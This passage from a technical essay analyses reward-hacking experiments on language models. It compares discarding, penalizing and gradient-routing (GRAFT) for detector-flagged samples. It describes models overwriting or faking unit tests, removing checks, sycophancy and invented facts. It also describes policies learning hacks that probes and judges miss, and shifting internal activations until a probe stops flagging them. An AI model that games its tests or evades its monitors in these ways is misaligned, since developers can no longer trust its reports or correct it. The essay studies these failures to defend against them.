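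In 2026, hacks outnumbered correct responses during training in four of the ten seeds, even though no response labelled as a hack had contributed to the policy gradient.

The two results are compatible. If each run has a 40% chance of a breakout, there is about a one in five chance that none of three runs will have one. The 2025 runs were also half as long, so a slow rise may not have had time to become a breakout. The 40% rate is itself uncertain, since four breakouts in ten seeds is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

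### Why overwriting spread

The perfect detector flagged only one of the three kinds of response that overwrite the tests. In a breakout run that Wong and colleagues plot, the other two kinds became most of the kept rollouts. Of these, failed attempts receive a reward of only 0.5, so the update does little to reinforce them. Correct responses that overwrite the tests receive 3.5, and the update reinforces every token in them, including the replacement test function.

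The definition of a hack adds a selection effect. A wrong solution counts as a hack only if the response also overwrites the tests. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems whether or not it overwrites, overwrites on 10% of responses, and always passes its own tests when it does. To keep the numbers simple, let a pass earn 1 and a failure 0. Out of 100 rollouts:

| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
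|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tests alone | 18 kept, reward 1 | 72 kept, reward 0 |
| Overwrites the tests | 2 kept, reward 1 | 8 discarded |

All of the kept responses that overwrite the tests are correct, compared with a fifth of the other kept responses. The update therefore favours overwriting the tests, even though doing so doesn't help the policy solve problems.

A wrong solution has an implied reward of 0 if it leaves the tests alone. If it overwrites them, the code discards it, which gives it an implied reward equal to the kept average, 20/92 or 0.22. A wrong solution therefore does better by overwriting the tests. The average implied reward is 0.37 for responses that overwrite and 0.20 for the others, a gap of 0.17. With no intervention the gap would be 0.80, so discarding leaves 22% of the original incentive to overwrite.

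In this example, the remaining fraction always equals the kept average, which rises as overwriting spreads, from 33% when half of all responses overwrite the tests to 71% when nine in ten do. This is the same survivorship bias as in the earlier X and Y example. It depends on a similar assumption, that training can more easily change whether the policy overwrites the tests than whether its solution is right.

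With a fifth of the pull, overwriting should take about five times as long to spread, or 400 to 500 steps instead of 80 to 100. It should take less if the policy gets better at solving problems, since that raises the average over the kept samples. This roughly fits the slow rise within 200 steps and the breakout in some seeds within 400. The estimate is crude because it ignores the division by the standard deviation and the luck involved in first sampling a rare behaviour.

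### A narrow label or a lack of pressure

Wong and colleagues offer two explanations for the breakouts. One is that the label was too narrow, so samples with behaviour closely related to hacking stayed in the training data. The other is that without a penalty, nothing teaches the policy that the hack is the bad behaviour.

In the example above, either widening the label or replacing discarding with a penalty would remove the pull toward overwriting. If the detector flagged every overwrite, overwriting would have an implied reward of 0.20, the same as the average for other responses. With the original narrow label and a penalty of 1, a wrong solution would earn 0 whether or not it overwrote the tests. The 2025 runs with penalties used the same narrow label and had almost no hacking, which is consistent with this.

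The two explanations predict different results for a policy that already overwrites the tests often. One could take a checkpoint that does so on 30% of responses and continue training it while discarding every overwrite, using perfect labels. If the label was the only problem, the rate should fall, or at least never climb. If the lack of pressure against overwriting matters too, the rate should stay near 30% in some seeds and climb in others, while a penalty on every overwrite should lower it in all of them. Repeating the original experiment from the untrained model with this broader label would be easier but less informative, because the rate starts at 0.09% and could end near zero with either no pressure or strong pressure against overwriting. Neither set of runs includes either test.

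Some indirect evidence suggests that related behaviour matters. In 2025, a penalty based on a probe that was only 80% accurate during training eliminated hacking, while a penalty based on simulated labels that were 90% accurate left hacking at an average of 15%. The probe may have reacted to early signs of hacking that the strict label ignored. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied a similar task in which models can rewrite the evaluator. The models first attempted rewrites that failed, then retreated, and later hacked successfully. A detector that ignores failed attempts would leave that first stage in the training data.

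If discarding mostly preserves the hack rate, the rate at the start of training matters a lot. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. When they removed every hack from those solutions, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

### Detectors that make random errors

In 2025, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the perfect labels. At both accuracies, penalizing flagged samples prevented hacking better than discarding them did, but it also caused a larger reduction in what the model learned about programming.

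The derivation explains most of this. Suppose the policy hacks on 10% of responses and solves 35% of problems when it doesn't hack, which is about the solve rate Wong and colleagues report when hacking breaks out. An honest attempt then earns 1.55 on average and a hack earns 3.5. The table shows a hack's average reward, actual or implied, minus the policy's average. With no detector, the difference is 1.76.

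| Detector accuracy | Discarded, kept-only baseline | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.41 |
| 70% | +0.56 | +0.68 |
| 50% | +0.88 | +1.76 |

With 90% accuracy, discarding removes most of the push towards hacking, but only the penalty reverses it. Discarding can't, because detected hacks have no effect on training and each missed hack still gets a higher reward than the average kept sample. With 50% accuracy, neither treatment helps, because the penalty falls equally on hacks and honest attempts, and discarding a random half of the batch only leaves less data to train on.

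In the 70% row, the penalty does slightly worse than discarding, which doesn't fit the 2025 result. With three seeds per treatment, the difference could be due to chance.

One penalty run with 90% accuracy ended in hacking. A hack's average reward there is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while a failed honest attempt earns 0.5, or 0.2 after allowing for mistaken penalties. Hacking therefore earns more on a problem that the policy never solves. Honest attempts earn more on average only on problems that the policy solves more than 20% of the time, and its average solve rate was 20% when training began. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would make hacking the worse choice even on problems that the policy never solves, but each false alarm would take more reward away from an honest solution.

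The same comparison suggests why easier problems reduce hacking. In 2026, hacking emerged in every unmonitored run on the standard problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model could already solve 49% of the problems. Honest successes raise the group's mean reward, so a hack's reward exceeds the mean by less.

### When most of the batch is gone

Two of the discarding runs in 2025 failed more dramatically. In one, the probe's accuracy started high and then fell sharply, until the code was discarding more than half of all rollouts. Missed hacks then dominated the updates, and hacking took over within a few steps.

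A missed hack gets a larger advantage when the code removes the others. Suppose a group of sixteen rollouts contains eleven hacks and five failures. With no detector, each hack has an advantage of +0.67 after division by the standard deviation. If the detector catches ten of the hacks, the remaining one is the only success among six rollouts, and its advantage is +2.24. The hacks' total advantage falls from 7.4 to 2.2, but all of it now reinforces the kind of hack that the detector misses.

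The second run used a language model as the judge. The trained model's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, the judge began flagging nearly all of them, and hacks rose to almost 100% of the few rollouts that remained.

Wong and colleagues attribute these failures to the smaller effective batch. A smaller batch would make the updates noisier, but a detector that discarded hacks and honest solutions at the same rate would leave their proportions unchanged. For hacks to dominate the kept rollouts, either the detector must flag honest responses more often than hacks, or hacks must already be so common that the missed ones outnumber honest solutions. If a policy hacks on 80% of responses and solves the problem honestly on 5%, a detector that is right 90% of the time leaves 8 missed hacks per 100 rollouts and only 4.5 honest solutions.

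False alarms clearly contributed to the results in the judge runs. The judge caught 85% to 95% of hacks during training but was right only about half the time overall, so it must have flagged many honest responses. Two of the three runs that discarded flagged responses ended in hacking, while penalizing them instead still gave some protection. Across all the 2025 detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four discarding runs and one penalty run, with the same number of runs for each method.

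### Probes and judges in the larger study

For the 2026 runs, Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on examples of deception unrelated to programming, since a developer may not know in advance which hack will appear. They gave their standard judge, a much larger model called Qwen3 235B, a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The table uses their measurements on held-out coding responses, many from models that had already learned to hack.

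| Detector | Hacks kept | Other responses kept | Hacks' chance of being kept, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 87% | 99% | 0.88 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 49% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 12% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Judge | 33% | 97% | 0.34 |

The last column compares how much the detector reduces hacks with how much it reduces everything else. At the standard threshold, half the hacks stay in the update and earn full reward. As expected, hacking still emerged in runs that discarded the samples this probe flagged. When judges flagged the samples, discarding them had no advantage over penalizing them.

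The table describes the detectors before training, and they got worse as the policy changed. Over the first three seeds with a judge penalty, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The policy had moved towards hacks that the judge rated as harmless, mostly because they were presented differently. Simulated detectors with random errors did as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, and sometimes better, because random errors give the policy no consistent weakness to exploit.

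Penalties reduced hacking more when the detector had more influence on the reward. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop it, and the policy learned the hack without needing to evade the detector. When the penalty was very large, growing with the probe's score up to twice the reward for a correct solution, the policy in 40% of runs stopped solving problems and wrote trivial or garbled responses that the probe didn't flag.

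Discarding flagged samples should be much less prone to this failure. Under a penalty, an unflagged useless response gets a higher reward than a flagged honest failure, so the policy can raise its reward by becoming useless. When the code discards the honest failure, the failure's implied reward is the average reward of the kept samples. In any group with some success, that average is at least as high as the reward for a useless response.

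### Drift in the probe's readings

A policy can get past a probe in two ways. It can write different text, using hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Or its internal activations can change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues call the second effect representation drift. To measure it, they run the probe on the trained model and the original model for the same responses, then subtract the original model's score from the trained model's. Scores range from 0 to 1.

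Standard probe penalties produced an average drift of −0.24. The policy changed its text first, and the drift appeared only after hacking was common. The drift was concentrated at the layer the probe read and a nearby one. Wong and colleagues contrast this with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), an earlier study of training against deception probes, and conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause drift, even when no gradient passes through the probe.

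The most worrying case was a penalty run with the lenient threshold, which looked like a success because hacking never took hold. At first the probe flagged about 60% of responses, all of them mistakenly, and by step 400 it flagged almost none. Drift had reached about −0.2, and the probe caught only 48% of a fixed set of hacks, down from 89%. It had become much less useful for catching later hacks, and nothing in the responses would have revealed the change.

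Discarding caused no drift, even in runs where the policy learned to hack. The implied reward may explain why. Under a penalty, every flagged honest response loses 3 points, so the policy gains from anything that lowers the probe's score. When the code discards flagged responses and uses a kept-only baseline, an honest response flagged by mistake effectively receives the average reward of the kept responses, which is what honest responses earn on average anyway. The policy can still gain by writing hacks that the probe misses, but it gains nothing by lowering the probe's score on honest responses, which are the great majority early in training.

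Some of the drift under penalties may have another cause. Training with no probe also lowered the readings at the same layer, by 0.17 on a fixed set of hack transcripts, perhaps because a model that practises hacking comes to represent it as less deceptive. This can't fully explain the drift, because the run with the lenient threshold drifted without any hacks to practise on, and the discarding runs that learned to hack didn't drift.

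Wong and colleagues recommend discarding flagged samples rather than penalizing them when the detector is a probe, and setting the threshold low enough to catch most hacks. This advice does more to keep the probe useful for measurement than to prevent hacking. A low threshold catches many of the attempts that the strict label missed, but on the coding task it would also discard about 40% of the responses that aren't hacks, which again risks leaving too few samples in the batch.

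Wu and Tang take the opposite approach, using a similar internal signal to lower the GRPO advantage of responses that look like shortcuts. They report that this suppresses hacking more robustly than steering the model's activations during generation. Lowering the advantage effectively penalizes those responses, so the drift results give a reason to check whether the signal stays accurate during training.

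### The cost to performance

In the 2025 runs, discarding flagged samples damaged programming ability less than penalizing them. With equally accurate detectors, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When a detector flags an honest solution, discarding it only wastes the sample, while penalizing it teaches the policy to avoid whatever the solution contained.

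With perfect labels, both treatments produced models that coded better than those trained on a version of the task with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that the policy may learn something similar to overwriting even when overwriting has no effect, and that removing such responses also removes poor reasoning. The reported significance (p < 0.01) comes from comparing average scores problem by problem, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. With three runs per treatment, the advantage could be luck. The 2026 study reaches the more cautious conclusion that no treatment fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

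### Medical advice and biographies

The 2026 study also tested discarding on two tasks where responses can hack the reward to varying degrees. In the first, the model answers patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis. Half of these suggestions are wrong. The hack is sycophancy, since the model earns a reward of 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, compared with 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer.

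A standard probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then switched to discarding, lowered the probe's threshold and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Each change contributed, and together they cut the hack rate by 22.4 points compared with no intervention, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. They also lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge treatment cut the hack rate by a similar 23.2 points without lowering performance.

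The hack was easier to suppress by discarding samples here, because a sycophantic answer gets only half the reward of a correct one. In groups where the average reward is above 0.5, ordinary training already makes the hack less likely, and discarding can be counterproductive. If 60% of the kept answers are right and the rest get nothing, discarding a hack is equivalent to giving it their average reward of 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would have received.

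In the second task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person and earns reward for factual accuracy, quality and the number of facts. The loophole doubles the weight on the number of facts, and the model learns to invent facts. The same three changes to the probe treatment reduced hacking by only 9 points, while the best judge treatment reduced it by 86.2 points, which suppressed it completely. Wong and colleagues undid the changes one at a time and found that discarding flagged samples and using easier problems had each made the probe treatment slightly worse.

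The probe was probably too inaccurate for the choice of treatment to matter. It flagged 68% of the hacks and 32% of the honest biographies in its test data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. If it still flagged 32% of honest responses during training, it flagged hacks no more often than honest responses, and discarding flagged samples removed roughly a third of the batch at random.

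Wong and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version of the 2026 paper that their improved treatments reduced hacking on these two tasks from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they claim only that some of the treatments returned hacking to its level before training.

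## Detectors with blind spots, and routing gradients instead

If a detector misses hacks at random, every hack has the same chance of getting through. Real detectors also have blind spots, which are kinds of hacks they never flag. A blind spot does more damage than the same number of random misses because the policy can learn to use only the hacks that the detector never flags, as happened with the probes and judges in Wong and colleagues' coding runs.

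### How a blind spot changes the kept rollouts

Ward and colleagues built a small task that shows the effect. A language model answers simple questions about household objects and earns 1 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, a flaw in the scorer adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to a total of 0.3. The detector flags the last three words but never "indeed".

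Suppose a policy answers every colour question correctly, and adds "actually" to 8% of its answers and "indeed" to 2%. The table gives each answer's actual or implied reward minus the policy's average. Its last column shows where small natural-gradient steps lead.

| Treatment of flagged answers | Plain answer | With "actually" | With "indeed" | Final mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.010 | +0.090 | +0.090 | 80% "actually", 20% "indeed" |
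| Discarded, whole-group baseline | −0.003 | +0.007 | +0.097 | 11% "actually", 89% "indeed" |
| Discarded, kept-only baseline | −0.002 | 0 | +0.098 | 8% "actually", 92% "indeed" |
| Penalty of 2 | +0.150 | −1.750 | +0.250 | 100% "indeed" |

An answer with "indeed" receives a reward of 1.1 in every row. An answer with "actually" receives the same reward when there is no detector, and starts out four times as common. Discarding removes the "actually" answers from training, so "indeed" has the highest reward among the answers left. All four treatments end with a hack in every answer, so the detector affects only which word the policy uses. A developer who measured hacking by the flag rate would see 80% without intervention and 8% with discarding and a kept-only baseline, and would conclude that discarding had nearly solved the problem.

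Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If one answer in a group of 32 contains "indeed" and the other 31 are plain and correct, the answer with "indeed" gets an advantage of +5.6.

### Six small tasks

The object questions are one of six tasks on which Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. In each task, the scorer doesn't reward the hack on half of the prompts, and the model can learn to recognize those prompts. The last two columns show how often the untrained model produced each form of the hack.

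| Task | Rewarded hack | What the detector misses | Detectable form at start | Undetectable form at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | saying it several times | repeats with other words in between | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | the four words above | answers without "indeed" | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Sort a list | copying it unsorted | copies with commas or other text in between | 1.4% | 3.3% |
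| Questions about objects | the four words above | answers with only "indeed" | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Questions about cities | the four words above | answers without "indeed" | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Object questions from a persona | flattering words | answers without "beautiful" | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Models trained with either discarding or a penalty still hacked, but almost only in undetectable ways. Ward and colleagues plot these rates but don't give percentages.

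The derivation explains the two results differently. A penalty gives the detectable form a lower reward than an honest answer, so the policy stops using it. Discarding with a kept-only baseline should only hold the detectable form near its starting rate, which averaged 3% over the six tasks. The two treatments may therefore look alike only because detectable hacks were rare at the start. If training began with a policy that used the detectable form in half its answers, a penalty should still remove it, while discarding should leave much of it.

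Ward and colleagues tuned the tasks so that ordinary training would teach the detectable form and penalties would fail to suppress the undetectable one. They therefore included only tasks on which penalties failed. The experiments show what can happen when a detector has a learnable blind spot, but not how often real detectors have one.

A detector can also develop a blind spot during training. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detectors for cheating in generated code, one penalty used a simple word-frequency detector. By step 240, this detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating had returned, appearing in 46% of the training rollouts that passed the tests. The paper's main detector, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

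### Why the training record doesn't reveal missed hacks

More careful logging can't expose a blind spot, according to a result by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the program accepts every correct response, and they define a hack as a wrong response that the program accepts.

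The argument compares two cases. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The program returns the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and generates the same responses. The logs are therefore identical, and any alarm computed from them goes off equally often whether or not hacks exist. Nor can any correction computed from the logs guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among the accepted responses leaves the logs unchanged, but a correction that removed hacks would then remove correct answers.

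A detector adds information only about the forms of hacking it catches. If it never flags a form, those hacks and honest successes both appear in the logs as unflagged responses with full reward, so the earlier argument still applies. That argument rules out a guaranteed way to tell them apart, but a developer may still guess which successes are suspicious, through luck or knowledge of the task.

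Moya and colleagues test a correction that uses audits instead of discarding samples. Each audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. They use the audited hacks to estimate the direction in weight space that makes hacks more likely, remove the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate, and subtract the rest from the GRPO update. If each accepted response is audited with probability ρ, each audited hack is weighted by 1/ρ, the inverse-probability weighting described earlier.

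They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The program checks only the last pair. Each prompt contains a hint whose last pair is right and whose other digits are wrong, so copying the hint is a hack. The table gives average results over five seeds after 20 rounds of training.

| Training | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
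| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with a random quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Random audits of a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing them all. But the weighting requires every accepted response to have some chance of being audited, and responses in a blind spot have none. In a separate simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues fixed in advance which responses the audits could cover. When the audits covered only a small share of the hacks, the final hack probability remained high. This simulation didn't use the weighting, so it isn't a clean comparison with the random audits.

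The GRPO row contains another warning. Hacks and correct answers earned the same reward, and the natural-gradient model used above would have kept their ratio constant. Moya and colleagues show that ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. For a softmax over one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N,

rate of change of log(p_H / p_G) = p_N (p_H − p_G).

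The more common of the two accepted responses gains on the other. The digit model started with more hacks than correct answers, which is consistent with this, although a language model isn't a table of three responses. A missed hack may therefore become dominant without earning a higher reward than correct answers, if it is already more common.

### Sending the gradient elsewhere

Discarding flagged samples and penalizing them both create an incentive for undetectable hacks. Gradient routing tries to avoid this by training on every rollout and using the flags only to decide which weights each rollout updates.

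Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tried it on a small navigation task. An agent on a five-by-five grid should walk to a square called Diamond and avoid one called Ghost. Each square is under oversight with some probability, and the training code receives a record of which of the two the agent reached only if that square is under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight.

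The experiment compared three treatments. Training on all episodes, with a reward for reaching any square not known to be Ghost, taught the agent to avoid Ghost under oversight and seek it otherwise. Discarding unlabeled episodes did not produce a working policy, however long training ran. Routing sent Diamond and Ghost episodes to separate parts of the network, and Cloud and colleagues then used only the Diamond part. With 5% oversight, routing did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

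At 10% oversight, 81% of grids have neither square under oversight, and discarding removes every episode on those grids that reaches a square. The agent therefore never learns from success on the kind of grid it meets most often. The smaller dataset doesn't explain why discarding failed, because training eventually succeeded when Cloud and colleagues instead chose the same share of episodes at random and labelled all of them.

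Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models under the name GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). They freeze the original model and add two adapters of equal size, which are small sets of extra neurons in every layer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. The developer keeps one adapter and deletes the other after training. Training then repeats these steps:

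1. The model generates rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the detector flags some of them.
2. The code computes advantages from the rewards, which the flags don't change.
3. Each unflagged rollout updates both adapters.
4. Each flagged rollout updates only the removable adapter, with its gradient doubled.
5. The model also generates some "anchor" rollouts with only the retained adapter switched on, usually on a related task that has no loophole. These update only the retained adapter, so that it learns to work alone.

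For the retained adapter, this amounts to discarding the flagged rollouts, so the derivation applies directly. Under plain discarding, the policy that generates the data gains more from an undetectable hack than from a detectable one, whereas under GRAFT it should gain equally from both. Several details of the algorithm help keep these gains equal.

### The baseline, the doubling and the optimizer

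Ward and colleagues compute the baseline from the kept samples only, because a baseline computed from the whole group gave the retained adapter a negative average advantage and made it less stable. They argue that, because baselines cancel, this change helps "without changing the policy which is learned in expectation".

That argument holds for the two adapters together but not for the retained one alone. The retained adapter weights unflagged rollouts by 1 and flagged ones by 0, while the removable adapter weights them by 1 and 2. Raising the baseline by δ therefore adds δ∇f to the retained adapter's expected update and subtracts δ∇f from the removable adapter's, where f is the flag rate and each gradient is taken with respect to that adapter's parameters. The two changes offset each other in the combined policy if the adapters influence it equally.

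The earlier example, with 20% correct answers, 50% failures and 30% detected hacks, illustrates this. Each entry is the push on one type of response relative to the average push.

| Baseline | Adapter | Correct | Wrong | Detected hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | retained | +0.65 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| Whole group | removable | +0.35 | −0.65 | +0.85 |
| Kept only | retained | +0.71 | −0.29 | 0 |
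| Kept only | removable | +0.29 | −0.71 | +1.00 |
| Either | both together | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

The combined push is the same with either baseline, exactly twice that of ordinary training. But the developer deploys only the retained adapter, and switching from the whole-group baseline to the kept-only baseline reduces that adapter's push towards detected hacks from +0.15 to 0. With the whole-group baseline, the retained adapter would learn detected hacks just as a model trained with plain discarding does. The kept-only baseline therefore changes what the deployed model learns in expectation, and is a better choice than the stated justification suggests.

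The doubling matters for the policy that generates the rollouts. With it, correct answers, undetected hacks and detected hacks all get the same total push of +1.00. Without it, and with a kept-only baseline, an undetected hack would get +1.21 and a detected one +0.50. The flags would then act as a reward signal favouring undetected hacks, as Ward and colleagues point out.

In small groups the balance is only approximate, because the own-sample shrinkage described earlier affects only the kept rollouts. With four kept rollouts in a group, it reduces their push by a quarter.

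Adam's rescaling would also distort the balance between the two adapters. Suppose flagged and unflagged rollouts contribute equal gradients in the same direction. Routing gives the retained adapter 0.5 times the ordinary gradient and the removable adapter 1.5 times, but Adam would rescale both to a full-sized step. Ward and colleagues therefore base the rescaling on the gradient that each adapter would have received without routing, which keeps the steps at 0.5 and 1.5 times the ordinary size.

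### What keeps missed hacks out of the retained adapter

None of these corrections prevents the retained adapter from learning undetected hacks. In the example, each undetected hack gives the adapter a push of +0.71, the same as a correct answer. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the adapter might still learn little from them.

Detected hacks may leave the policy with little incentive to explore others, because once it reliably earns full reward from a detectable hack, switching to an undetectable one adds no reward. Ward and colleagues describe this as a lower advantage for undetectable hacks. But detected hacks don't enter the kept-only baseline, so an undetected hack still gets a large advantage when it occurs, and the protection comes from how rarely that happens.

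The removable adapter may also make undetected hacks likely before the retained adapter learns anything about them. A policy gradient changes a response's probability less when that probability is already close to 1, so the retained adapter would receive smaller updates. Ward and colleagues call this effect inoculation.

The last possibility is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Detected hacks create features in the removable adapter that are also useful for other hacks. An undetected hack then mostly strengthens those existing features, so the retained adapter does not need to develop its own. Ward and colleagues looked for this in the gradients of their small models, but the gradients did not separate strongly between the adapters. They call their evidence for absorption weak.

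In the six small tasks, the models learned to hack while both adapters were on, but they didn't shift towards undetectable hacks. In some of the tasks they produced undetectable hacks throughout training, so reduced exploration can't fully explain why they didn't shift. With the removable adapter deleted, the models hacked less than those from any other tested method and did the intended task better than the original model.

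The anchor rollouts in these tasks included hacks. They came from the same task, with a penalty of 2 for flagged responses, and made up 128 of the 640 rollouts in each step. The small-task results therefore reflect both routing and a penalty on a fifth of the data. Without anchors, hacking stayed low, but performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two tasks and below the original model's in another.

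Ward and colleagues also made the detector miss some of the detectable hacks at random, so that it caught 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of them. At every level, GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty of 2, and it often still reduced hacking substantially when the detector caught only 10%. However, GRAFT also often did worse on the intended task. The penalty is weak at 10% partly because the average deduction for a detectable hack is then 0.2, while flattering words can add up to 0.9 to the reward in the persona task, so even the detectable hack still raises the reward on average. The sweep did not include discarding.

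### An 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game

For a larger test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the game from *Countdown-Code*. The model receives a few whole numbers and must combine them, using each once, to reach a target. It returns its solution and the test that checks it, and the scorer runs that test. The model can therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, removing the check that it used each number once, or making the problem easier. The detector catches every test that always passes and nothing else.

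The starting model, which had already trained on example solutions that included some hacks, cheated on 4.7% of attempts, including 2.0% where it wrote tests that always pass. With a penalty, the policy stopped writing such tests and learned to remove the number check on about 26% of attempts. A developer who could see only detected hacks would have preferred a penalty model over the other baselines, even though it cheated on 28% of attempts and the detector would flag none of them.

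With GRAFT, the model wrote always-passing tests on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and the other kinds of hack did not spread. Deleting the removable adapter reduced hacking to 1.6%. According to an appendix, the resulting model solved 79.2% of problems on a version of the game with no loophole, compared with 60.2% for the starting model. That is a gain of 19 points, but the main text gives it as roughly 16.

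In a control run where every rollout updated both adapters, removing one left the model hacking on about 22% of attempts, with similar performance on the game. Deletion alone therefore isn't enough, and the flags must have helped concentrate the hacks in one adapter. Unlike in the small tasks, anchors made no significant difference here. Without them, the hacking rate was 0.4% and the solve rate was 77.8%.

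Ward and colleagues didn't test discarding on this game, so the direct comparison between discarding and GRAFT in reinforcement learning comes from the six small tasks. The derivation predicts that discarding would keep always-passing tests near 2% and let the missed hacks spread.

GRAFT's advantage over other methods also depended on how many prompts allowed hacks. When only half did, every method reached about the same solve rate, and GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting asks for or permits hacks in the training prompt and drops that instruction afterwards.

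The removable adapter learned something slightly broader than one trick. On LeetCode problems in a similar format, the model with both adapters hacked on 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the expected test answers into the solution, a method it had not practised in the game. Deleting the removable adapter brought the rate down to 9.9%, close to the starting model's 11.5%. In four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the adapter had little effect on hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

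### A supervised comparison with a larger model

Ward and colleagues also applied GRAFT to Qwen3-32B, using supervised learning instead of a policy gradient. The model learned to imitate transcripts from Terminal Wrench, a collection of programming tasks that stronger models had solved either honestly or by cheating. Half the training transcripts contained hacks, and a random fifth of those were labelled. Because the dataset is fixed, discarding the labelled transcripts simply lowers the share of hacks from 50% to 44%.

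The evaluation used 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling the model to cheat. With that prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, while a model with two adapters but no routing hacked on roughly 80%. GRAFT matched the solve rate of the model trained on hack-free data. Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run.

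Ward and colleagues note that refusing to cheat when told to may not be desirable, since the model is ignoring its user. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the adapters without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. One exception was discarding only the labelled transcripts, which resulted in more hacking. Because the labels covered a random sample of hacks, the experiment tests a detector that catches too few hacks, not one with a blind spot.

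### Where routing fails

GRAFT leaves the reward for hacking in place, so the share of flagged rollouts can grow until every rollout is flagged. Ward and colleagues produced this failure with a version of the sorting task in which the model couldn't easily tell which prompts rewarded the hack. The model tried to hack on all of them, so there were no honest attempts to reinforce and the retained adapter did not learn to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts. Plain discarding should be less prone to this failure than GRAFT, since it doesn't directly reinforce the detected hacks.

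Even without a collapse, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Unflagged successes update both adapters, so some of the skill ends up in the adapter that the developer deletes.

Routing can also fail to remove the hacks. In the addition task, the detector originally caught answers with "indeed" and missed the other three words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two sets, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Similar swaps succeeded in two other tasks, which they attribute to a substantial share of the hacks remaining detectable. In the addition task, the swapped detector would catch only about a fifth of the hacks at the start, down from four-fifths. But the starting share can't be decisive on its own, because the detector for the object questions also catches about a fifth at first, and GRAFT worked there. The outcome probably depends on whether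 the detectable form spreads during training, and Ward and colleagues had chosen the original detectors so that it would.

The detectors in the reinforcement learning experiments were fixed rules with simple blind spots, and all the tasks ended after a single response. Ward and colleagues did not test language models as judges, which can make less predictable errors. They varied how many hacks the detector missed, but not how many honest responses it flagged. A false alarm trains the removable adapter on an honest solution at double strength and keeps the retained adapter from learning from that solution. If a judge flagged the most capable solutions because they looked unusual, removing the adapter would delete much of what the model had learned from them.

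## Wrong answers and uniform groups left out

Some methods use the reward, rather than a separate detector, to choose what to discard. One common rule discards every wrong answer. Another discards a whole group of rollouts if they are all right or all wrong.

### Training only on right answers

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a form of rejection sampling. It samples several responses to each prompt, keeps those with the highest reward (normally the right answers), trains the policy to imitate them, and then samples again from the updated policy.

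To imitate a response y, the training code follows ∇log π(y). A right answer therefore contributes 1 × ∇log π(y) and a wrong answer contributes nothing. This is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. If p is the probability of a right answer, the expected update is

E[ R ∇log π ] = ∇p.

Discarding the wrong answers doesn't bias this update, because it implicitly gives them the baseline reward of 0, which is what a wrong answer should get. A whole-group baseline would multiply the update by 1 − p without changing its direction. A kept-only baseline, which is the better choice when the discarded samples are hacks, would stop training here, because every kept rollout has a reward of 1 and so would have an advantage of 0.

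The divisor also matters across prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out which function of p each of several methods maximizes. The table shows how strongly each method weights ∇p for a single prompt, assuming large groups.

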